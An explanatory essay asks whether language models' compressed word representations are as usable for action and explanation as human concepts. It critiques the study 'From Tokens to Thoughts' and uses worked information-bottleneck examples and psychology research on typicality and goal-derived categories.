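# Can the compressed concepts of language models be as usable as human concepts for action and explanation?

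## Concepts, compression and what it means for a concept to be usable

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar lists. Psychologists have spent half a century measuring how people sort things into categories such as birds and furniture, and which members they consider good examples. When researchers compare the two, they find that the model's lists group words roughly as people do but show less of the finer structure of human concepts. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The finer structure may help people choose what to do or explain why something happened, but a system may also be able to do both well with concepts that are structured very differently.

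### Concepts and typicality

According to *Concepts and categories* (Rips, Smith and Medin, 2012), cognitive scientists generally agree that a concept is a mental representation. A category is the set of things that the concept groups together. Someone who has the concept of a bird can still be mistaken about which things are birds. Concepts matter most when we meet something new. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of walking into an unfamiliar classroom. You have never seen these chairs or this projector, yet you know where to sit and what the projector will do. If somebody mentions that the projector has a halogen bulb, you will probably expect other projectors to have one too.

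The word "concept" has a second use, which causes some confusion. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, separates the representation from the body of information a person draws on when using it (birds have feathers, this one may fly off), and calls only the representation a concept. Some philosophers would do without representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the abilities view, on which having the concept of a cat amounts to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Combining these views gives a working definition that suits both people and machines, in which a concept is an internal representation that a system uses to sort things, draw inferences about them and decide what to do. This definition leaves open whether anything inside a language model qualifies.

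Robins and penguins are both birds, but people rate the robin as a much better example of one. Psychologists call this judgement typicality, and it affects which sentences sound natural in everyday English. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Rosch points out that a penguin can correctly be called "technically a bird", but a robin can't, because it is more than technically a bird. She also considers a sentence about twenty or so birds twittering on the telephone wires outside a window. The sentence still works if "birds" is replaced with "sparrows", but becomes ludicrous with "turkeys".

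How often people meet an animal explains only a little of this. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) proposes that the typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. A robin is small, flies, sings and nests in trees, like many other birds. A penguin does not fly or sing, and it swims with fin-like wings, which makes it more like a fish. People also sort typical members fastest, and children learn them first.

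Rosch gives a caution that applies to any comparison of people with models: typicality ratings measure people's judgements but don't show how the mind stores a category. People could produce the same ratings from a summary description of birds or from memories of individual birds. So if a model's internals don't match the ratings, the model differs from what people say about birds, but this doesn't show that it differs from how people represent them.

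### How a language model represents a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input layer has a table that assigns each token a row of numbers, called its static embedding. The word "bat" gets the same row whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so the two meanings get different numbers, which researchers call contextual embeddings. Studies need to distinguish the two kinds because they capture different things. A static embedding represents a word without a sentence around it, which is roughly how participants in the classic rating experiments saw words, but it leaves out most of the model.

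Models also differ in what they compute and how they learn. An encoder model such as BERT represents a word using the text on both sides of it, and learns by filling in missing words. A decoder model such as Llama uses only the preceding text, and learns by predicting the next token. A base decoder has had only this training, while an instruction-tuned one has also been trained to follow requests. This further training may well alter the model's concepts. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, argues that it leads a model to organise its representations around what people prefer in an answer rather than what comes next in a text. A result about BERT is therefore weak evidence about Llama, and a result about a base model is weak evidence about the chatbot made from it.

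An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and that space has no lines drawn in it to mark off the birds. To get categories, researchers usually run a clustering algorithm, most often k-means:

1. Choose a number of clusters, K, and place K centres in the space.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its points.
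4. Repeat the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The procedure reduces the average squared distance between the points and their centres. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm draws sharp boundaries between them. The model may work without assigning a robin and a penguin to the same cluster or to different ones. A point near its cluster's centre is geometrically central, but experiments are needed to show whether this is related to what people mean by a typical bird.

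### Three things called compression

Much of the argument about models and concepts runs through the word "compression", and people use the word for at least three things.

In text compression, the aim is to store a text in as few bits as possible and get it back exactly. Prediction does this. If a model assigns probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to each token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, an ideal code for the whole text has length

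$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \ \text{bits.}$$

A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token to which it gave 1/8 takes three. The practical method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual next token, then divides that slice the same way. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string "AIXI". The letter A, with probability 0.45, takes the slice from 0 to 0.45, and the I after it narrows that to 0.09 to 0.36. At the end, a single number inside the last slice identifies the whole string, and a wider slice needs fewer binary digits. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) explains that a receiver needs the identical model and settings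 to run the process backwards.

The sum above is also the loss that next-token training minimises, so learning to predict text and learning a short code for it are the same task. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces an early neural version of this connection to Schmidhuber and Heil, who in 1996 coupled a small character-predicting network to a text coder. The compression is lossless. If anything, training favours keeping distinctions, because if people write differently about penguins and robins, a model that treats the two alike needs more bits to encode the text.

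Representation compression, by contrast, loses information. In Conklin's example, a 3-megabyte JPEG replaces a raw image of about 25 megabytes, and the missing detail can't be recovered. Similarly, a later layer of a network may carry less information about the exact input than the input layer did. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn by retaining only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective. A model that loses information this way can still compress text well, because a layer can drop a sentence's exact wording and keep what helps predict the next word.

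The remaining sense is sorting many items into few categories. Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, describe clustering as "most fundamentally a strategy for lossy data compression". Identifying one of eight equally likely animals takes three bits. If you sort them into two groups of four, naming the group takes one bit, but you lose the two bits that would identify the animal within the group. With more groups, each animal is closer to its group's average, but the label takes more bits. Still and Bialek stress that this trade-off alone does not determine a best number of groups.

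All of these are measured in bits, which makes them easy to confuse, but they are different quantities: the length of a coded text, what a layer retains about its input, and what a category label reveals about an item on a researcher's word list. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with the embeddings of more than 40 models. They write that minimising prediction error drives models toward representations that sacrifice nuance, which draws a conclusion about categories from a premise about text compression. That conclusion might be true, but it is a further claim about the effects of training that does not follow from the mathematics of prediction. Conklin's essay similarly moves from the compression of trillions of tokens into billions of weights to the arrangement of concepts inside the model.

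### What a compressed representation should keep

Lossy compression always raises the question of what to throw away, and information theory offers two standard ways to put it. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, replaces each item $X$ with a simpler stand-in $\hat{X}$ and looks for the replacement scheme that minimises

$$I(X;\hat{X}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})].$$

The first term, the scheme's complexity, is the mutual information between item and stand-in, which is the number of bits that one gives about the other. The second term, its distortion, is the average error $d$ from using the stand-in in place of the item. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily errors count relative to bits. If $d$ is squared distance, the best stand-in for a cluster is the average of its members, as in k-means.

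Everything then hangs on $d$. Invert the colours of a photograph, or rotate it, and a pixel-by-pixel measure reports a huge error, though for many purposes nothing relevant has changed; *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this case to show that the measure decides what counts as relevant. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that an arbitrary distortion measure is an arbitrary choice of features. They proposed naming instead the thing one wants to stay informed about, the relevance variable $Y$, and choosing a compressed representation $Z$ that minimises

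$$I(X;Z) - \beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

The objective is to keep as few bits as possible about the input and as many as possible about $Y$. When $\beta$ is zero, all inputs are grouped together. As $\beta$ grows, the finer distinctions that bear on $Y$ return. The user of the method has to choose $Y$. Tishby and colleagues note that for recorded speech, $Y$ could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the two call for different compressions of the same sound.

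A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose there are eight equally likely mushrooms, four red and four brown, and two of each colour are poisonous. Let $Y$ be whether a mushroom is poisonous, and set $\beta = 2$. The lowest score is best.

| Way of sorting | Bits kept about the mushroom | Bits kept about poison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
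| By poison | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All eight separate | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When the relevance variable $Y$ is whether an item is poisonous, sorting by poison scores best. Sorting by colour compresses just as much but gives no information about $Y$. If $Y$ is colour instead, the ranking of the two reverses. At $\beta = 1/2$, a single heap scores better than either, because a bit of information about $Y$ is then worth only half a bit of compression.

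In the solution that Tishby and colleagues derive, inputs belong together to the extent that they support the same predictions about $Y$. Merging robins and penguins into one concept therefore loses no information if $Y$ is whether the animal has feathers, but loses a lot if $Y$ is whether it will fly off when you approach. A claim that some set of concepts is "optimally compressed" is incomplete unless it specifies what the concepts are meant to predict.

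Words can be compressed representations. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp et al., 2018) models a speaker who has a colour in mind and must pick a word for it. Complexity is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's intended meaning, and accuracy is the number it carries about the actual colour. If a language had only one colour word, it would be as simple as possible, but listeners would learn nothing about the colour from hearing it. Having a separate word for every shade would make the language precise but very complex.

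### Usable for action, usable for explanation

A concept is usable for action if having it lets a system choose better in new situations, including those it was not trained on. If "usable" meant "like human concepts", the question would be settled by definition. Usability in the first sense can be tested by giving new cases to a system with the concept and to the same system with the concept removed or scrambled, then comparing their choices. For a mushroom picker, the new cases might be the species in a wood she has never visited. Picking safely in her home wood would not be enough, since she could do that from a memorised list.

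A concept is usable for explanation if the system can say why something is so, answer what-if questions and convey the concept to others. What-if questions are good at exposing a concept that captures only appearances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people, including children, say a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. A system that went by looks would say it is a raccoon. We can test whether a system can convey a concept by giving its explanation to a listener and checking whether the listener then sorts new cases better, so nobody has to judge how wise the explanation sounds.

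A concept can be usable for action without being usable for explanation, and vice versa. Vervet monkeys, another of Conklin's examples, sort predators into eagles, snakes and leopards and have an alarm call for each. This works well for them even though they have no account of what makes an animal a leopard. Conversely, a person who has just read a field guide might explain toadstools well and still pick the wrong mushrooms.

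Neither kind of usability is the same as human-like structure, which is the agreement between a model's representations and human judgements of category, typicality or similarity. Human-like structure may accompany usability, but a correlation with people's ratings of birds, for example, cannot by itself show that it does.

There are three questions here, and evidence on one does not necessarily help answer the others. First, is the nuance in human concepts useful for anything beyond reconstruction, meaning recovering an item's details more exactly from its category? Second, does next-token prediction move models toward human concepts, as it might because people wrote the text, or only toward whatever predicts text well? Third, what follows about understanding if a model could match every typicality rating and still fail in the unfamiliar wood, or succeed there with categories that no person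 would recognise?

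## The study that compared human categories with language-model embeddings

Much of the current argument about models and human concepts goes back to *From Tokens to Thoughts*, in which Shani and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, compared classic psychology data with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. They released a first version in May 2025 and presented the final one in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that models group words broadly as people do but agree only weakly with people about which members of a category are typical. They also found that models strike a better balance than people between compact categories and accurate ones. From this they conclude that human concepts are "inefficient", which is the least secure part of the study.

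### The words and the ratings

The human data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and come from three studies in the 1970s. The largest set of ratings comes from Rosch's 1975 paper "Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories", which used ten categories of concrete things: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. Rosch listed 50 to 60 members of each category, drawn from words that people in an earlier study had produced when given the category's name. Then 209 students rated every item from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). To distinguish typicality from preference, she explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, even to someone who would rather own the Pekinese.

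The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top item the best possible score. Her 1973 study had used six items from each of eight categories. She used six of those categories again in 1975, and the original items kept the same order within the much longer lists. Noise in the ratings is therefore unlikely to explain any poor agreement between them and a model's embeddings.

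The remaining data are deliberately messier. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, wrote 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit. One group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, and another 30 decided, in two separate sessions, whether it belonged to the category. Everyone accepted chairs as furniture and rejected cucumbers. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and often gave a different answer the second time. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy, with no clear line between members and non-members.

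Shani and colleagues needed a single category for each item, so the human categories in their study are tidier than the ones people use. They acknowledge that categorisation data may not capture the full complexity of human cognition.

### The models and their embeddings

Most of the models are decoders from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The encoders include BERT and two related models. For comparison, Shani and colleagues added Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. They also added the text encoders from CLIP, a system trained to match captions with images.

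All of these are open models, meaning anyone can download them and read their internal numbers. The companies behind the strongest closed models don't allow this, so those models couldn't be included. The newest models tested date from 2024 or early 2025. Today's frontier models may be similar inside, but nobody can tell from this study.

The first version used only static embeddings and listed this as a limitation. The final version adds contextual embeddings from the later layers. Static embeddings are awkward here because tokenizers often split the words on these lists into pieces, on average 2.19 per item for Llama and 1.65 for BERT. The static embedding of a split word is then an average of the vectors for its pieces, which also appear in unrelated words.

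Static embeddings could also mix together the different meanings of a word. The authors counted each word's senses in WordNet, a large dictionary database. The median is two, although "running" has 52, and they argue that ambiguity is too rare to explain their results. That seems reasonable for lists made up mostly of concrete nouns.

### Do the groups match?

To compare categories, Shani and colleagues ran k-means on each model's embeddings and set K to the number of human categories. They repeated this from a hundred random starting points and averaged the results. They then scored the match between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Let $U$ be an item's human category, $V$ its cluster and $I(U;V)$ the mutual information between them. Even random clusters share a few bits with the categories by luck, particularly when there are many small groups, so AMI subtracts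 the amount that chance alone would produce. In its usual form it is

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(U;V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right)-\mathbb{E}[I]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the chance amount and $H$ is entropy, the number of bits it takes on average to name an item's group. Identical groupings score 1 and chance-level groupings score about 0.

Averaged over models and datasets, AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The best-layer figure is slightly inflated because the authors picked that layer by its agreement with the same human categories. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached about 0.60 and beat the largest Llama models, which have roughly 200 times as many. In English, bigger models did no better than smaller ones.

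The authors infer from BERT's success that understanding and generation rely on different mechanisms. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a comparison between models that differ in age, tokenizer and training text as well as in architecture. To partly address this problem, they compared four families whose training data they could roughly match: GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5. The encoder again did better, but T5 is the only one of the four families that has one, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to its encoder.

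The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the word lists into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. In these languages, bigger models did match the human categories better. The researchers suggest that small models have seen too little non-English text. That is plausible, though the human categories still came from English speakers in the 1970s.

There is a problem with the numbers themselves. The appendix has a table of static AMI for individual models, and it does not fit the averages in the main text:

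| Model | 1973 words | 1975 words | 1978 words | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

No entry in the full table is higher than 0.29, so these figures cannot average 0.45. The column beside AMI is headed normalised mutual information, which is the same ratio without the correction for chance. It can't be negative, but many of the entries are. With matching definitions it also can't be smaller than AMI, but BERT-large on the 1975 words has 0.17 next to an AMI of 0.27. Swapping the two headings wouldn't fix this, because both columns contain negative numbers.

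The May 2025 version has the same figures, so the authors may have carried a faulty table forward. BERT-large scores higher than the large decoders either way. It is unclear how well an ordinary decoder's static embeddings recover human categories, since an AMI of 0.45 would be a fair match and 0.02 almost none. The broad agreement between models and people is the less surprising finding, and most discussions of the study take it for granted, but someone should recompute these scores before relying on their size.

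### Do models and people agree about typical members?

For typicality, Shani and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how close each item's embedding is to the embedding of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. This correlation compares only the order of the items, and equals 1 if the embeddings rank them as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

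A selection of the results for static embeddings:

| Model | 1973 words | 1975 words | 1978 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

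Most decoders have correlations below 0.2, and on the 1975 and 1978 words all of them do. If you used embeddings with a correlation of 0.16 to guess which of two birds people consider more typical, you would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With Word2Vec's correlation of 0.44, you would be right about 65% of the time. Some of the small correlations are statistically significant, but the 1975 data has more than 500 words, so even a correlation of 0.09 is significant.

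The 1973 column deserves less weight than the others because it covers only 48 words, six from each of eight categories. CLIP's 0.53 comes from that column, and on the larger datasets its text encoders fall behind Word2Vec. Word2Vec was trained without pictures and does as well or better on most of the words, so these results don't show that learning from pictures brings a model closer to how people think of birds.

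The study repeated the test with contextual embeddings, using the layer where each model's clusters best matched the human categories. Agreement on typicality mostly got worse for the models that had scored highest with static embeddings. BERT-large went from 0.38, 0.28 and 0.25 to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, and CLIP dropped from 0.53 to 0.13. A few models improved, among them Phi-2, which rose to 0.33 on the 1973 words, but there was no general pattern. So a layer that separates birds from furniture well can still be poor at placing robins nearer to "bird" than penguins. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, August 2026) reran the comparison on the same dataset and again found weak agreement on typicality.

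The sign that indicates agreement with people depends on the rating scale, because a low rating means a good example on the scale Rosch used and a poor one on the scale McCloskey and Glucksberg used. In the May 2025 version, BERT-large has correlations of −0.43 and −0.20 on the 1973 and 1975 words and 0.21 on the 1978 words, so it agrees with people on all three. The final version presumably reverses the 1973 and 1975 scales, since all its correlations for BERT-large are positive, but the caption still describes high ratings as less typical. The caption also describes the measure as the distance from an item to the centre of its cluster, while the text describes it as the distance to the category's name. These can give different results, because the embedding of "bird" need not be at the centre of the embeddings of individual birds.

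The main finding still holds under either sign convention and in every language tested. The distance from an item's embedding to that of its category's name is only weakly related to how typical people think the item is.

### A score for compactness and accuracy

Shani and colleagues then asked how well each set of categories trades complexity against distortion, and combined the two in one score, $\mathcal{L}$.

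The complexity term comes from a guessing game. Somebody picks one of $|X|$ items at random. Before you know anything, naming the item takes $\log_2|X|$ bits. If you learn that it belongs to category $c$, which has $|C_c|$ members, you still need $\log_2|C_c|$ bits. Larger categories come up more often, so the average over all items weights each category by its size. What the category label has told you is the difference:

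$$I(X;C)=\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c|\log_2|C_c|.$$

For the distortion term, replace every item by the average position of its category, and take the mean squared distance between the items and their replacements:

$$D=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c\sum_{x\in C_c}\lVert x-\bar{x}_c\rVert^2.$$

The score adds the two, with a weight $\beta$ that the authors set to 1 in their main comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta D.$$

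A lower $\mathcal{L}$ is better. If every item is its own category, there is no distortion and $\mathcal{L}$ is $\log_2|X|$, the number of bits needed to identify an item. If all items are in one category, the label takes no bits and $\mathcal{L}$ is $\beta$ times the spread of the whole collection. Good categories should have a lower $\mathcal{L}$ than either extreme.

On all three datasets, k-means clusters had clearly lower $\mathcal{L}$ than the human categories at most values of K. This held for contextual embeddings and even more strongly for static ones. Cluster entropy, which is higher when the items in a group are more varied, was also lower for the k-means clusters. The paper concludes that models compress aggressively and lose semantic richness, while people keep representations that are inefficient by this standard because they are useful for generalising, causal reasoning and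 communication. It adds that the score might behave differently with other models or representations.

The study did not test the proposed benefits of rich human categories, namely that they help anyone generalise or communicate. It did compare $\mathcal{L}$ with models' scores on a general-knowledge exam, and found no significant relation.

### What the score leaves out

The eight mushrooms from the earlier example illustrate what $\mathcal{L}$ measures. We can number them by their exact colour, with the four reds as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the four browns as 11, 12, 13 and 14. The odd-numbered ones, two of each colour, are poisonous.

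Suppose you sort by colour. As before, the label carries one bit. The reds average 2.5. They differ from that average by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the mean of the squared differences is 1.25. The browns give the same mean, so $\mathcal{L}$ is $1+1.25=2.25$.

Suppose we now sort the mushrooms by poison. The label again takes one bit. The poisonous mushrooms are 1, 3, 11 and 13. Their average is 7, and they differ from it by 6, 4, 4 and 6, so the mean squared difference is 26. The edible ones also give 26, so $\mathcal{L}$ is 27.

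| Way of sorting | Complexity | Distortion | $\mathcal{L}$ with β = 1 | Bits about poison | Bottleneck score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heap | 0 | 26.25 | 26.25 | 0 | 0 |
| By colour | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 1 |
| By poison | 1 | 26 | 27 | 1 | −1 |
| All eight separate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Sorting by poison scores worse on $\mathcal{L}$ than not sorting at all, because it uses one bit and barely reduces the spread of colours. Yet it is the only way to form two groups here that separates what you can eat from what you can't. Sorting by colour scores very well, but you have an even chance of being poisoned whichever group you eat from. If you use the information bottleneck instead, with poison as the relevance variable, sorting by poison scores better than sorting by colour, as the last column shows.

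Shani and colleagues describe their approach as an information bottleneck framework, but unlike the original bottleneck, their objective $\mathcal{L}$ has no relevance variable outside the embeddings. Its term for meaning is the squared distance between vectors, which is the kind of distortion measure chosen in advance that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek designed the bottleneck to avoid.

A defender of $\mathcal{L}$ could fairly object that real embeddings contain much more than colour. People write differently about poisonous mushrooms, and a language model's embeddings may well reflect that. If each mushroom gets a second number, 0 if it is edible and 20 if it is poisonous, $\mathcal{L}$ becomes 102.25 for sorting by colour and 27 for sorting by poison. So a low score can go with useful categories, provided that things that differ in ways that matter are already far apart in the embeddings.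 We can't use $\mathcal{L}$ to check whether they are, because it is calculated from those same distances.

The score also adds bits to squared distances, whose size depends on the units. Dividing all the original colour numbers by ten shrinks every distortion a hundredfold. Sorting by colour then scores 1.01, sorting by poison 1.26, and a single heap 0.26, so the best choice is now not to sort the mushrooms at all, although the mushrooms themselves are the same. The problem is less serious when comparing two groupings of the same embeddings, since both use the same units, but it makes comparisons between models hard to interpret unless the embeddings are first put on a common scale. The authors did vary $\beta$, which has the same effect as changing the units, and found that the balance between distortion and complexity stayed fairly stable for encoders and shifted more for decoders.

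### Are human categories inefficient?

Computing distortion requires coordinates, but the psychology studies supplied only words, categories and ratings. The coordinates for both the human categories and the k-means clusters therefore come from the model's embeddings. The categories and clusters are two ways of dividing the same points, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well each summarises the words' positions in the embedding space.

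This gives the clusters a large advantage. For any K, k-means searches for the division with the lowest distortion, which is one of the two terms in $\mathcal{L}$. The human categories could have lower distortion only where k-means had missed the best division. K-means can miss it because it stops when it can't improve its current arrangement, but on average it is unlikely to do worse than categories that people formed without seeing these vectors.

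Higher distortion does not necessarily mean a worse $\mathcal{L}$, because $\mathcal{L}$ also includes a complexity term. When groups don't overlap, complexity depends only on their sizes and is highest, at $\log_2 K$, when all $K$ groups are equal. Splitting eight mushrooms four and four gives a complexity of one bit, while splitting them seven and one gives only 0.54. People's categories could therefore make up for higher distortion if they were uneven in size.

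At equal K, the makeup of these word lists almost guarantees that the human categories do worse on $\mathcal{L}$ than the k-means clusters. Rosch used exactly six items for each of eight categories in 1973, so their complexity is 3 bits, the highest possible for eight groups. In 1975 she used 50 to 60 items for each of ten categories, which puts their complexity within a hundredth of a bit of the maximum, 3.32 bits. The k-means clusters with the same K can't have noticeably higher complexity, and theirs will usually be lower because nothing keeps the clusters equal in size.

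Those sizes are also just the lengths of the lists that a psychologist drew up, and have nothing to do with how people think. If she had asked about 500 birds and ten weapons, the same students with the same concepts would have had a much lower complexity score. The 1978 data are less clear-cut, since the sizes of the categories depend on which borderline items count as members. But a score that assumes sharp boundaries overstates the complexity of what people do. If people call bookends furniture one day and not the next, the category label carries less information about the item than it would with sharp boundaries.

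Human categories would come out as inefficient even if every word's embedding were a list of random numbers, because k-means would still find groups that fit the numbers better than "bird" and "furniture" do. The direction of the gap is therefore not evidence about training, though its size might be if researchers measured it against this random baseline. The result for cluster entropy has much the same weakness, because k-means groups similar vectors and so tends to produce clusters with little variety.

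A good score is not quite as automatic when K differs from the number of human categories, because adding clusters increases complexity while reducing distortion. Even so, k-means imposes these groups on the embeddings, so a good score for them is weak evidence that the model itself compresses aggressively.

Some of the study's results also fit badly with a simple trade-off between compression and semantic richness, in which lower values of $\mathcal{L}$ would go with less human-like structure. In the comparison with matched training data, the encoder side had lower $\mathcal{L}$ and agreed better with human categories. Static embeddings had lower $\mathcal{L}$ than contextual ones, and for BERT-large and CLIP they also agreed better with humans about typicality. These are only a few comparisons, and differences in scale between embeddings could distort them.

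Whether human categories are efficient depends on what information they are meant to convey. A set of categories can summarise a model's vectors badly and still be an efficient way to tell someone which colour you mean. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026), from the same conference, can therefore describe human categories as semantically efficient without contradicting Shani and colleagues.

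A fairer comparison would use a relevance variable defined independently of both the human categories and the model's clusters, such as whether an animal will fly off when you approach it or whether a plant is safe to eat. Researchers could then measure how many bits of information about that variable human categories and model clusters of equal complexity each provide. They could also test whether typicality ratings add information once the category is known. If knowing that a penguin is a poor example of a bird helps you predict that it won't fly away, then typicality ratings contain useful information that $\mathcal{L}$ cannot measure.

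## The view that human concepts keep detail because action and explanation need it

Psychologists who think human concepts are rich for a reason usually start from the fact that people use concepts for many purposes. Shani and colleagues draw on this idea to interpret their results, writing that the apparent inefficiency of human concepts "may reflect optimization for adaptive flexibility". They cite *The Big Book of Concepts*, a survey by the psychologist Gregory Murphy, in support, but they did not test this interpretation.

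A worse $\mathcal{L}$ score also does not show that human categories keep more detail about the world. The case that they do therefore rests on older work in psychology, which supports it much more strongly.

### What people do with a concept

Psychologists have mostly studied how people sort things, and the comparison with embeddings also measures sorting. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) argue in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that sorting is only one of several uses of concepts. A doctor who has diagnosed a disease uses the concept of that disease to predict which treatments will work. If you recognise a bare-chested young man in blue and yellow paint as a football fan, you can explain why he is bellowing in the street. People also use concepts to plan and communicate, and combine them into new ones such as "chocolate rash", presumably a rash from eating chocolate.

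These jobs have competing requirements. Very narrow categories support many inferences because their members have much in common, but a new object may not fit any of them. Solomon and colleagues conclude that no single way of representing and processing concepts will be best for every job.

In an experiment by Brian Ross, participants diagnosed made-up diseases from their symptoms and then chose treatments, each of which depended on only some of the symptoms. When participants later made more diagnoses, they were more accurate with the symptoms that had mattered for treatment, and they also thought those symptoms had occurred more often. Choosing treatments had changed their concepts of the diseases, but selectively. This is better evidence that people keep useful detail than that they keep detail in general.

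People may also organise the same things in more than one way. When Medin, Lynch and Coley asked landscapers to sort trees, the landscapers used groups that suited their work, such as shade trees, ornamental trees and weed trees. When they had to make biological inferences from one tree to another, they switched to a botanical classification. Ross and Murphy similarly found that people used categories such as fruit and meat to infer whether a food is sweet, and categories such as snacks and breakfast foods to infer whether people eat it in the morning. Researchers who compared a model only with the landscapers' sorting would miss the botanical classification that landscapers also know.

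In a 2003 review, Markman and Ross concluded that what people learn about a category depends on how they use it. People who learn by sorting items concentrate on the features that tell categories apart, while those who learn by predicting an item's missing features learn more about what each category's members are like.

Murphy and Medin made the case for explanation in a 1985 paper about what holds a category together. They proposed that people's beliefs about how the world works, which they called theories, determine which similarities count. Similarity alone, the usual answer, is not enough because any two things are similar in endless ways. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, each weigh less than a tonne, and neither can hear. If a guest at a party jumps into the pool fully dressed, you may well conclude that he is drunk, even though jumping into pools is probably not on your list of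 the features of drunk people. You reach that conclusion because drunkenness would explain what he did, which you can see only if you know something about what alcohol does to people.

### Categories made for a goal

People sometimes put a category together on the spot to achieve a goal. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of things to take from a burning house, which include children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These have almost nothing else in common. Ordinary categories follow properties that tend to occur together, such as having feathers, flying and building nests. Ad hoc categories cut across these clusters. This one groups the dog with the stereo and leaves out most other mammals, though the dog has far more in common with them.

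To form this category, you have to know roughly what dogs and stereos are worth to you and whether you can carry them. This knowledge plays no part in telling dogs from cats or stereos from televisions, so a concept that contained only what ordinary sorting needs would be no help.

Barsalou tested whether such categories also have good and bad examples. He gave people sets of six items and asked them to pick out the members of a category, then rank all six by how good a member each was. The categories included "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". Across his experiments, ad hoc categories were much less established in memory than fruit or furniture, but their typicality gradients were just as pronounced.

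Barsalou showed in 1985 that typicality in goal-derived categories depends on closeness to an ideal rather than average resemblance to the other members. The ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, so the best examples are the foods closest to zero, even though most of what dieters eat has more. This is the best evidence that typicality can guide action, because the most typical thing to save from a fire is also the one to grab first. The finding doesn't carry over easily to ratings of birds or furniture, where raters aren't given a goal.

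### What word meanings have to support

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) apply this tradition to language models. They list five things word meanings must let a person do and compare each with what a model could learn from text alone.

| What word meanings must support | Example | What Lake and Murphy think text-only models lack |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a scene or understanding a description | Saying that a knife on the table is dirty | Any link between words and how things look |
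| Choosing words to suit a goal | Asking for a butter knife when someone hands you the wrong kind | Ideas and goals that come before the words |
| Following instructions | Picking up the knife and leaving the spoon | Any response other than more text |
| Combining concepts | Working out what an "apartment dog" is | Reliable use of background knowledge |
| Revising beliefs | Learning that dolphins are mammals | Consistent beliefs that a sentence could change |

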